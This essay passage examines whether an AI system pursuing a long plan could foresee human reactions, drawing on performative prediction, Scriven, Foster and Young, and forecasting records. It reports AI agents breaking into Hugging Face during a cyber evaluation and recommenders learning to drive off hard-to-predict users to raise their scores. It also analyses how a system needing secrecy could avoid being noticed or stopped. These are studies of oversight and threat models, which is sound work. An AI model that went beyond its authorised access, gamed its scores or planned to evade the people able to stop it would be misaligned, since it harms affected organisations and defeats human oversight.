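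All of these policies are harder to use for a plan that depends on speed or secrecy. Building up reserves takes time, and a large stock of money or goods attracts attention. Small reversible steps take longer than a single large one and give other people more chances to notice a pattern. Trials and repeated simulations delay the start, and asking people how they would react reveals the plan. Such delays and disclosures do little harm to a retailer, but they could ruin the plan of a system that needs to keep it secret.

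In the survival model, a ten-step plan had about a 54% chance of surviving if every novelty was fatal and the system could not adapt. A more careful version that takes 50 steps has five times as many steps at which to meet a fatal novelty, so it does better only if its precautions reduce the share of novelties that are fatal to about a fifth or less. If they reduce the share only to 30%, the longer plan survives about 40% of the time, which is worse than the ten-step plan.

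This disadvantage shrinks for a system that already controls large reserves for ordinary reasons, because it doesn't have to build them up where others can see. An AI system that runs warehouses, accounts and contracts for many firms would already have such reserves. The people who might need to stop it can also keep reserves, such as staff who still know how to do the work without it, but they would have to pay for them even in years when nothing goes wrong.

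## Whether agents that react to each other can predict each other

If suppliers find out that the buying agent expects to pay 20 for a product, they have reason to ask for 20 or more. This is a familiar kind of reaction, but the forecast has changed the price it was meant to predict. Townsend and his co-authors use the term "competitive recursion" for the back-and-forth that follows. If this recursion makes prediction impossible in principle, an AI system couldn't foresee people's responses even in a world where nobody invented anything.

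### Forecasts that come true after everyone has heard them

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that falsify it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect. That same year, Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls.

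Suppose that a trade association forecasts what share of shops will adopt a new defence against theft. Some owners who hear that many others will adopt it decide that thieves will leave the district anyway, and save their money. If the published forecast is *x*, the share that adopts the defence is 0.8 − 0.5*x*. A forecast of 80% then leads to 40%, and a forecast of 40% leads to 60%. But one forecast comes true:

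x = 0.8 − 0.5x, so x = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.53.

In this example, some forecast must match the result it produces. A forecast of 0% is too low, because 80% of shops then adopt the defence, and a forecast of 100% is too high, because only 30% do. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the forecast and the result must be equal somewhere in between. Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem from topology to extend this reasoning to many quantities at once. The extension requires outcomes that stay within a bounded range and respond to the forecast without jumps.

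A forecaster may still be unable to find the correct number. Palacio-Vera objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that she would have to know the whole rule, including how far people will believe her. If the shops give the forecast only half as much weight, the correct figure is 0.8 / 1.25 = 64%, and publishing 53% would lead 67% of them to adopt the defence. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in a well-behaved economy, unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

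Sudden jumps in how people respond to a forecast are a more basic problem. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that some voters may support a candidate only while he seems to be losing, so the vote can drop suddenly once a forecast puts him above 50%. Similarly, if 70% of shops adopt the defence when fewer than half are forecast to, and 40% adopt it otherwise, no forecast comes true.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets round this by letting the forecaster randomise. If she announces 49% in 32 cases out of 100 and 50% in the other 68, the average forecast and the average result are both just under 50%. Perdomo proves that a learner can find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average and pass a set of further tests chosen beforehand. The learner doesn't need to know the rule in advance, and the rule can have jumps, as long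 as the outcomes are bounded. But the guarantee doesn't make individual forecasts accurate. In the example, every announcement is wrong by at least ten percentage points.

However, an AI system with a plan needs to know what will follow from each action it might take, and it rarely needs to publish a forecast that comes true. The *reaction map* is the rule that gives the state of the world resulting from each action or forecast. Somebody who knows the map for the shops can predict privately that announcing 50% will lead 40% of them to adopt the defence, even if the map has a jump. The circularity returns only if people discover the private prediction or work it out, and then react to it too. Grunberg and Modigliani themselves concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is making a correct private forecast.

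Knowing how people react to forecasts is sometimes not enough to predict what they will do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A forecast that the bank will survive and a forecast that it will fail would each come true if depositors believed it, so the forecaster also has to know which one they will believe. A less detailed forecast would be no easier to make, since this one already covers only whether the bank survives.

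### Learning the map by retraining

In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the problem a general form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

In their framework, a model with settings θ produces data with the distribution *D*(θ) once somebody puts it to use. *D* is the reaction map for models. A model with settings θ\* is *performatively stable* if

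θ\* has the lowest average loss of any θ on data drawn from D(θ\*).

Retraining a stable model on the data that it has itself brought about gives the same model back.

Suppose sellers can infer the buying agent's price forecast from the offers it accepts, and the mean price is 10 plus *e* times the forecast. The agent adapts by regularly resetting its forecast to the latest mean price. With *e* = 0.5 and a first forecast of zero, its next forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5, approaching 20. An agent that knows this formula can anticipate the sellers' reaction by solving *x* = 10 + 0.5*x*, and forecast 20 immediately.

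Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining settles down in this way. The condition is

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness.

*Sensitivity* is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. *Strong convexity* is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and *smoothness* is a maximum on how fast its slope can change. If the condition holds, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. For the buying agent, which minimises squared error, the right-hand side is 1, so *e* must be below 1.

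With *e* = 1.2, the forecasts run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. Knowing the map wouldn't give the agent a self-consistent forecast either, because 10 + 1.2*x* is greater than *x* for every positive price. This example lacks the bounded range that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed. In practice, the retailer would run out of money and the straight-line rule would stop applying. The agent could still predict privately that a forecast of 20 would lead to a price of 34.

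In other cases retraining fails even though a correct forecast exists. Suppose that farmers plant more of a crop when the agent forecasts a high price, so that the price is 44 − 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 20 comes true. But an agent that starts at 10 and retrains by adopting the latest price as its next forecast will forecast 32, 5.6 and 37.3, in ever wider swings. If it moves only halfway towards the latest price each time, it forecasts 21, 19.9 and 20.01. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any learner converges to performative stability if it does well over many rounds compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, the standard that Raginsky and Nedić used. Repeated feedback is therefore much less of an obstacle than Morgenstern thought, provided that the map stays the same.

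### What a new kind of reaction does to the map

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Even in their simulation of credit scoring, which started from real data on borrowers, they wrote the rule for how borrowers altered their details to get a better score. The assumption may not hold for real sellers, who can change how they react.

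Suppose the agent has learned from its records that *e* is 0.5, but the sellers' new arrangement then raises it to 0.8. The agent forecasts 20 and pays 26. Only a forecast of 50 would now come true. The table shows what happens at several values of *e* if the agent resets its forecast to the latest price.

| True value of *e* | Price after a forecast of 20 | Forecast that would come true | Retrainings needed to come within 1 of it |
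|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 100 | 42 |
| 1.2 | 34 | none | never |

The first surprise greatly understates how much has changed. When *e* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the price after the first forecast is only 2 higher, but the price eventually settles at twice the level.

A cleverer agent would revise its estimate of the map, not just its forecast. From a forecast of 20 and a price of 26, it could calculate that *e* = (26 − 10) / 20 = 0.8 and immediately forecast 50. This works only if the rest of the map hasn't changed. If the new arrangement raised the base price from 10 to 16 and left *e* at 0.5, the agent would also pay 26, but the right forecast would be 32. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs to see the price that results from a different forecast. And if sellers ask for a share of the retailer's profits instead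 of quoting prices, there is no *e* to estimate.

Some methods allow for an uncertain map. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a form of retraining that works with a set of distributions around a reference one. An agent could use this to prepare for any *e* between 0.4 and 0.6, for example. The set would not include an arrangement nobody had thought of, unless its effects fell within the same range. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) classifies problems by how much access the learner has to the map. A system about to do something without precedent has very little access, because it can't observe the reaction until it has acted.

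Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a capable system should expect its own success to make its knowledge out of date, because the harder it exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to behave differently. They also think that the reactions are "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind": individuals will change their habits, institutions will revise their rules, and other algorithms will retrain. They give the example of financial regulators, who have repeatedly changed the rules in response to algorithmic trading.

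This seems to support coarse foresight, though such foresight is less useful when reactions feed strongly on each other, because the same error in estimating the map then changes the outcome more. An agent that knows sellers will adapt may still not know whether *e* will be 0.6 or 0.9, and so whether to budget for a price of 25 or 100. If it knew that *e* would stay between 0.1 and 0.3, a rough guess would be good enough, because the price would settle between about 11 and 14.

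### Changing the world to make it easier to predict

A forecaster can also improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, with numbers chosen here for simplicity, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is self-consistent, because it makes the chance of heads 75%. A forecast of 83% makes the chance of heads only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

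The forecast with the lowest error after people have reacted is the *performative optimum*. Perdomo and colleagues show that it lies close to any stable forecast when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. When sensitivity is higher, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst available model, measured by each model's error on the data it brings about. Perdomo's later paper proves a similar result for calibrated forecasts, which can match the observed frequencies perfectly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For instance, if a coin always takes on the bias the forecaster announces, a forecast of 50% heads is perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting any single flip, while a forecast of 100% heads is always right.

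Krueger and colleagues studied whether AI systems would learn to exploit this. If a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away is *present* whenever doing so would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the training method lets the system learn to act on it, and *hidden* otherwise.

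Besides the test with two random quantities, the researchers had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating would help it in the next round, but it was designed to optimize only for the current one, so it should always have defected. Some agents learned to cooperate with their future selves anyway. In a simulated news service, adding the outer loop that copies better learners over worse ones made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. As a remedy, the researchers regularly moved each learner to a different copy of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the two small tests but not in the news service. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, the results show that a change in training can bring out the incentive, but not how strong the effect would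 be among real readers.

A system that behaves like this needs less foresight because it reduces the number of surprises. If the retailer scored the buying agent on the accuracy of its forecasts, the agent might learn to favour sellers with steady price lists until the more inventive ones left the market. It would then not have to predict any of their inventions. But sellers who leave may set up elsewhere or complain to the regulator, and the agent would have learned nothing about either in training.

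### Somebody who always does the opposite

The reactions discussed so far come from people who pursue their own interests and don't care whether a forecast is right. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers somebody whose main aim is to prove the predictor wrong. Suppose a seller must deliver either early or late, and mainly wants to do what the buying agent has not predicted. She has all the agent's information about her and enough computing power to draw the same conclusions from it, so she works out what the agent predicts and does the opposite.

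The agent gains nothing by keeping its prediction secret or reversing it at the last moment, because she can calculate both the prediction and the reversal. Scriven concludes that the agent's information leads either to a false prediction or to none. He adds that it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way, so the limit isn't unique to humans.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Richardson point out that the proof rests on a hidden assumption that both sides can finish their calculations. To predict the seller, the agent has to work through her reasoning, which includes her attempt to work through the agent's. Suppose, for illustration, that to finish, each side needs at least one more hour of computing than the other has. If the agent has ten hours and the seller nine, the agent finishes and the seller doesn't, so she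 never learns the prediction and can't deliberately avoid it. If she has eleven hours, the agent fails to finish and can only guess. They can't both finish, however many hours each has.

For any given seller, some sufficiently powerful predictor could succeed, but a sufficiently powerful seller could also evade any given predictor. Lewis and Richardson see this as a contest of computing power rather than as essential unpredictability. A fast AI system might well win such a contest against a person.

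The seller can also avoid being predicted by tossing a coin, which takes no computing power. Scriven notes that if someone chooses at random among *n* options, a predictor has a 1/*n* chance of being right, and Lewis and Richardson accept that a good enough random device makes a person as unpredictable as anything in nature. Even then, as Scriven points out, a predictor can be more confident in less informative predictions. If the seller picks one of 50 delivery dates at random, the agent can be certain that she will pick one of them, and 98% confident that it won't be the 14th.

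Scriven also discusses the case in which the predictor and the chooser are the same. An AI system with a long plan is in this position because people's later reactions will depend on its later actions, so it must predict its own choices. If it works out today which of two offers it will accept next month, it has gone through all the reasons for the decision and has more or less made it. This is close to Popper's claim about a predictor's own future results. More computing power helps little, because it also makes the system being predicted more powerful.

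A system can avoid part of this problem by committing itself. If it adopts a fixed spending limit, it can predict that it will stay within the limit without knowing what it will buy. However, commitments also make the system easier for others to predict. Sellers who discover the limit will know when the system has to stop bidding.

### Players who never learn each other's next move

Scriven's seller wants to be unpredictable for its own sake, but in many contests being unpredictable is profitable. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use the game of matching pennies, in which players A and B simultaneously show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. When each player knows that the other is playing for one dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.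 Neither can predict the other's next choice, but each knows the other's probabilities.

Foster and Young then replace the dollar with prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and each player knows only how much she herself likes each prize. A strictly rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good to her. Suppose B, after watching ten rounds, thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B would be indifferent only if her tastes satisfied an exact equation containing that number. If her tastes could have been anything within some continuous range, the chance of this is zero. So B chooses one side for certain, and by the same reasoning so does A.

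Suppose both players are good predictors. If A is going to show heads, B foresees it and shows tails. But then A should have foreseen that and shown tails too, in which case B should have shown heads. Whichever sides they show, at least one of them makes a bad forecast in each round.

The argument so far applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove a version for players who look ahead, in games of this type with slightly uncertain payoffs. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning the average squared error of her forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. This holds however the players learn, as long as they learn only from each other's moves.

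Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown earlier that players do learn to predict each other if each gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. If both players start by assuming that the other tosses a biased coin, for example, each responds by choosing one side for certain, so each is using a strategy to which the other gave no probability.

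The theorem depends on perfect rationality. Real players don't notice tiny differences in value, so they may choose almost at random when two moves seem about equally good, and an opponent could then learn their probabilities. Foster and Young also limit their claim to the players. An outside observer may see the share of heads settle over time, even though the players never learn to forecast each other.

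The average payoff can be predictable too. In the game for one dollar, a player who tosses a fair coin will break even on average, whatever the other player does. Over 100 rounds, her average result per round will be within 20 cents of zero about 95% of the time. A plan of many small contests could rely on this average, but a plan that depended on winning five particular rounds would succeed only one time in 32.

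### When one side is faster or knows more

An AI system and the people around it are unlikely to be evenly matched, so results that assume equal opponents may not apply. Foster and Young's players learn only from observed moves. A system that also had B's private messages, or a good model of how she thinks, might predict her next move and win nearly every round. If B noticed and began choosing her moves by coin toss, the system would lose its advantage, however intelligent it was.

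Coin tossing protects B because both her moves are equally good when she randomises. In many real contests, the options aren't equally good. A small supplier who chooses at random between accepting a bad contract and going out of business is unpredictable but no better off. A system with enough control over people's options might not need to know which one they will choose, because it has ruled out the choices that would hurt it. This is a form of omissive predictability.

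Better information may also lose its value once the system uses it. Scriven remarks that a predictor who acts on secret knowledge reveals that he has it, and the other side then improves its own predictions or starts to randomise. He advises waiting until the gain is very large. People could therefore underestimate a system's foresight if they judged it by the system's everyday behaviour.

Retraining faster does little to help an agent learn the reaction map if others react slowly. An agent that retrains every day could complete the 16 retrainings in the table in about two weeks, but only if sellers responded every day. If they revise their prices once a quarter, the same process takes four years, however fast the agent computes. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI developers can change a system in days, while laws, skills and customs take weeks to years to adjust. A system that learned from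 its first few months of data might wrongly conclude that nobody would react.

Speed and information about past play do not protect a player when the game changes. Suppose B finds a way to keep her coin hidden until A has shown his. She now wins every round, and A goes from breaking even on average to losing one dollar per round. More records of the old game would not have helped A foresee this, as with Polhill's missing symbols.

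## How foreseeable past reactions were: three cases

People who trust coarse foresight expect a planner to predict the general kind of reaction correctly, even when its details come as a surprise. This section checks that expectation against old forecasts in three cases: the spread of penicillin-resistant bacteria, the growth of the food supply after 1968, and the response to AI incidents in 2026. For each case, the question is whether anyone predicted in writing that a reaction would come, as well as its kind, timing, form, and effect on the outcome. For example, a new law is a kind of reaction, and its form is what the law requires.

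### Penicillin and resistant bacteria

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould on one of his culture plates was destroying the bacteria around it. The mould made penicillin. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming warned that too small a dose could make microbes resistant, and he advised people to use enough. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin in a shop for a sore throat and takes too little to kill the streptococci. They become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works.

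Fleming's prediction soon came true, as ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics* recounts. The bacteriologist Mary Barber tested staphylococci from patients at a London hospital and found that about 14% resisted penicillin in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. Fleming had given no date, saying only that the time "may come" when anyone could buy the drug.

Fleming was right that resistance would develop but mostly wrong about how. It first became common in hospitals, where doctors chose the dose, rather than among people treating themselves. From 1947, Britain allowed penicillin to be sold only on prescription. Barber concluded that most hospital patients with resistant infections had caught strains that were already resistant. These strains made an enzyme that destroys penicillin, so a dose large enough to kill other staphylococci removed their competitors. Using enough penicillin would not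 have prevented this. The streptococci that cause most bacterial sore throats, which were Fleming's own example, still respond to penicillin eighty years later.

People could have known about the enzyme, because Edward Abraham had described it in 1940 with Ernst Chain, who shared Fleming's prize. Later resistance mechanisms were surprises. Around 1960, researchers in Japan showed that genes for resistance to several drugs can pass together from one species of bacteria to another. Doctors began using methicillin around that time. It was one of the better versions of penicillin that Fleming had also expected chemists to make, and it withstands the enzyme. By 1961 a British laboratory had found staphylococci that resisted methicillin by a different mechanism.

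Fleming foresaw that resistance would kill people, but not how many. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistance to antibiotics of all types directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Yet resistance has not made Fleming's discovery useless, and penicillin and its relatives remain among the most widely used drugs in medicine.

Fleming's warning is a fairly easy test of foresight, because he was predicting more of something he had already seen. He said that microbes readily became resistant in the laboratory and that this had "occasionally happened in the body". His warning was enough to show that medicine would need new drugs, but it was a poor guide to precautions, because those depended on how resistance would spread.

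### Food supply after 1968

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that humanity had lost the battle to feed itself. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. The forecast gave only a direction, a rough size and a decade, but it was still badly wrong. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Ethiopia and Bangladesh, killed a few million people, and food production grew faster than population.

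New varieties of wheat and rice were a large part of the reason. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico had bred wheat with short, stiff stems that could carry heavy ears of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertiliser. An institute in the Philippines did something similar with rice. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

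These crops already existed when Ehrlich wrote his book. In 1966, India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed, and the Philippine institute released its best-known rice. In March 1968, about two months before the book came out, the head of the American aid agency used the phrase "green revolution" in a speech about the new varieties. In *Population and Panaceas* (1969), Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren reviewed technical ways of producing more food and argued that none could keep pace with unchecked population growth. In a 1970 textbook, he and Anne Ehrlich discussed the green revolution and doubted that it would be enough.

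Both works came after the forecast, so they don't prove what he had considered when he made it. But they suggest that his main mistake was misjudging the new crops rather than overlooking them. He still expected shortages when he was clearly considering the crops, because he underestimated how much they would yield and how quickly farmers would adopt them. In 2004 he told the magazine *Grist* that starvation had been less extensive than he or the agricultural experts he had consulted expected.

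Borlaug said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the green revolution, if fully carried out, could provide enough food for the next three decades. This forecast was as coarse as Ehrlich's, but it held up well. Borlaug had the advantage of knowing the crops and having seen the first large harvests. The case therefore shows that an outsider's coarse forecast can fail because of something insiders already understand, not that nobody could foresee the innovation.

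Ehrlich's forecast was also stronger than it needed to be, because it ruled out every remedy. A more cautious forecast, that hundreds of millions of people would be at risk unless crop yields rose quickly, would not have been proved wrong.

Acting on the stronger version could have done serious harm. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock had argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries they believed it could not save, including India. Ehrlich supported this approach. A government that followed it would have withdrawn help from India just as the harvests began to improve.

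Borlaug began his work in the 1940s, so the new crops were not a response to Ehrlich's book, and no opponent designed them to defeat a plan. This makes them different from the reactions to an AI system. They show how innovation can overturn a forecast, but we can learn little from them about innovation by people who are trying to stop somebody.

### The response to AI incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities at the time and says the agents acted on their own. The main events that followed are below, with a judgment on how each relates to the breach.

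| Date in 2026 | Event | Did the breach cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Yes |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | Probably in part |
| 9 September | Members of a US Senate subcommittee demand answers from OpenAI | Yes |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI says it will do the same | Unclear |
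| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | No, later discoveries did |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Unclear |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on AI controls | Probably in part |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission investigation | It may have begun earlier |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Yes |

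The effects are clearest where people gave the breach as their reason for acting. One example is OpenAI's admission, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) dates to 21 July. The senators wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. The lawsuit also centres on the breach, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). California wants a court to order monitoring and secure testing, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA* (2026) traces the case to an inquiry that the state's attorney general opened in September, and quotes OpenAI's reply that it had published its findings, notified the organisations affected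 and strengthened its safeguards.

Even here, the breach was only one cause. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California also blames OpenAI for at least 80 other incidents. The breach may have mattered mostly because it drew attention to a pattern.

OpenAI's two pauses had different origins. Axios reported the August pause under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, which suggests a connection to the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had also warned on 7 August that its next model might reach the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale, which would have been a reason to slow down even without the breach. The September pause had later triggers. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed American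 government websites over the summer.

The promises about evaluators came out of a wider argument about the speed of AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match the commitment. Amodei's proposal came two months after the breach and may have been partly a response to it, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

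The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, best shows the risk of inferring causes from dates. It became public in late September and looked like a response to the breach, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI admitted responsibility. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, says that pressure from federal agencies grew after the breaches. Both accounts may be right if the FTC was already investigating and the breach gave it more to investigate.

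The White House accord also had earlier roots. In June, a month before the breach, the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining advanced models, apparently because of their cyber risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord calls for four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to verify that they work, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts notes that the controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which closely describes the breach. It also notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

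By early December the companies had agreed on deadlines but had not finished the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they committed to forming internal teams and hiring auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards were due by 31 January 2027, more than six months after the breach, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

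The link between the breach and the channel with China is weaker. Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* reported that the next exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a researcher who argued that such a channel would help in cases like the OpenAI hacks, because neither government could otherwise easily show that an attack was accidental. That is a good reason to have a channel, but neither government gave it. In mid-November the two sides had still not settled basic matters such as what counts as an incident. After the presidents met again that month, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the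 talks included this.

Earlier proposals had anticipated most of these kinds of reaction. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Miles Brundage and colleagues had proposed outside audits and the sharing of incident reports in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was already reportable under the EU's AI Act, though similar incidents in future may not be.

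Unlike the proposals, which said what people ought to do, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes what they might do. In it, a leaked memo about a disloyal AI system leads to public anger, subpoenas from Congress and closer government oversight. The real events included public concern, letters from senators and a form of oversight. But the trigger was a break-in, not a leak, and it came more than a year earlier than in the scenario. The scenario also didn't include anything much like the one-page voluntary accord. On the day the accord was signed, the president also ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, which would have been hard for anyone to predict.

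None of this shows how the reactions will affect AI development. The lawsuit was new in November, and several of the accord's deadlines fall after December. The table gives the answers for all three cases.

| What somebody wrote beforehand | Penicillin | Food supply | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a reaction would come | Yes | Yes, though Ehrlich expected it to fail | Yes |
| Its kind | Yes, resistance | Yes, higher yields | Yes, including pauses, audits and incident channels |
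| Its timing | No | Ehrlich thought it would be too late | The main scenario was over a year out |
| Its form | Mostly wrong | Largely known, since the seeds existed | Only in fragments |
| Its effect on the outcome | Deaths, but not their scale | Ehrlich was wrong, Borlaug largely right | Too early to say |

In all three cases, somebody knew in advance what kind of reaction would come. This supports the case for coarse foresight, but Ehrlich's mistake shows that knowing the kind of reaction may not be enough. He misjudged its speed and size, which are also coarse features. If a countermeasure arrives five years earlier than a planner expected, the planner may fail as completely as one who never thought of it.

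### Larger samples of forecasts

Three cases can illustrate a claim but can't show how often it holds. For that we need forecasts collected by someone who didn't know how they would turn out, or who at least didn't choose them based on their outcomes.

Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting advice Barak and Edelman cited, has one of the few sets of forecasts that cover decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions would break away. Over 25 years, the answer was "yes" for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions.

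The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

(f − x)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The averages across all three periods were as follows.

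| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the true average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column is a demanding comparison because it uses the true rate, which nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known. Specialists on nuclear weapons still had less than half its error. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong in 15 of 66 forecasts, while other forecasters were wrong in 37 of 83. But specialists on borders did no better than anyone else. Errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones. Forecasting decades ahead is therefore possible on some subjects, but expertise doesn't guarantee it.

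Most forecasters also underestimated how much risk builds up over time. A 10% chance in each five-year period amounts to about 41% over 25 years, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. People who forecast 10% or more for five years usually gave a lower 25-year figure than this calculation implies. A planner with the same habit would underestimate the chance of meeting opposition at some point in a long plan. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the errors, and helped most at 25 years.

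Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they attribute the result to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The forecasters worked quickly, at about one country per minute. The scale had steps of 10%, so anything much below 10% became zero, and 65% of all the answers were zero.

More fundamentally, every question in the study named the possible event in advance, so the results don't show how well people would cope with novelty.

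The nuclear specialists in the study gave a lower chance of nuclear war than the other forecasters did, and since no war happened, they scored better (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better). The researchers also calculated scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. In that history the specialists did worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. A good record in quiet times may therefore reflect confidence that nothing terrible will happen, and such a record is least useful when a catastrophe does occur.

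### How technology forecasts turned out

Technology forecasts are closer to the problem of invention. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of forecasts and found that only two had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they had a shorter horizon or used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. That fits the cases above, in which people predicted the kind of reaction better than its timing.

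*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is a later review that covered a wider range of subjects. Her team checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead, from documents that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had selected. They found 769 forecasts in 16 documents, established what had happened for 435 of them, and analysed 423. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1997 and 2003.

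All the forecasting methods beat uninformed guessing, and trend analysis beat expert opinion. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Mullins could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so a planner who read these documents when they were new would have had only rough guidance about which forecasts to trust.

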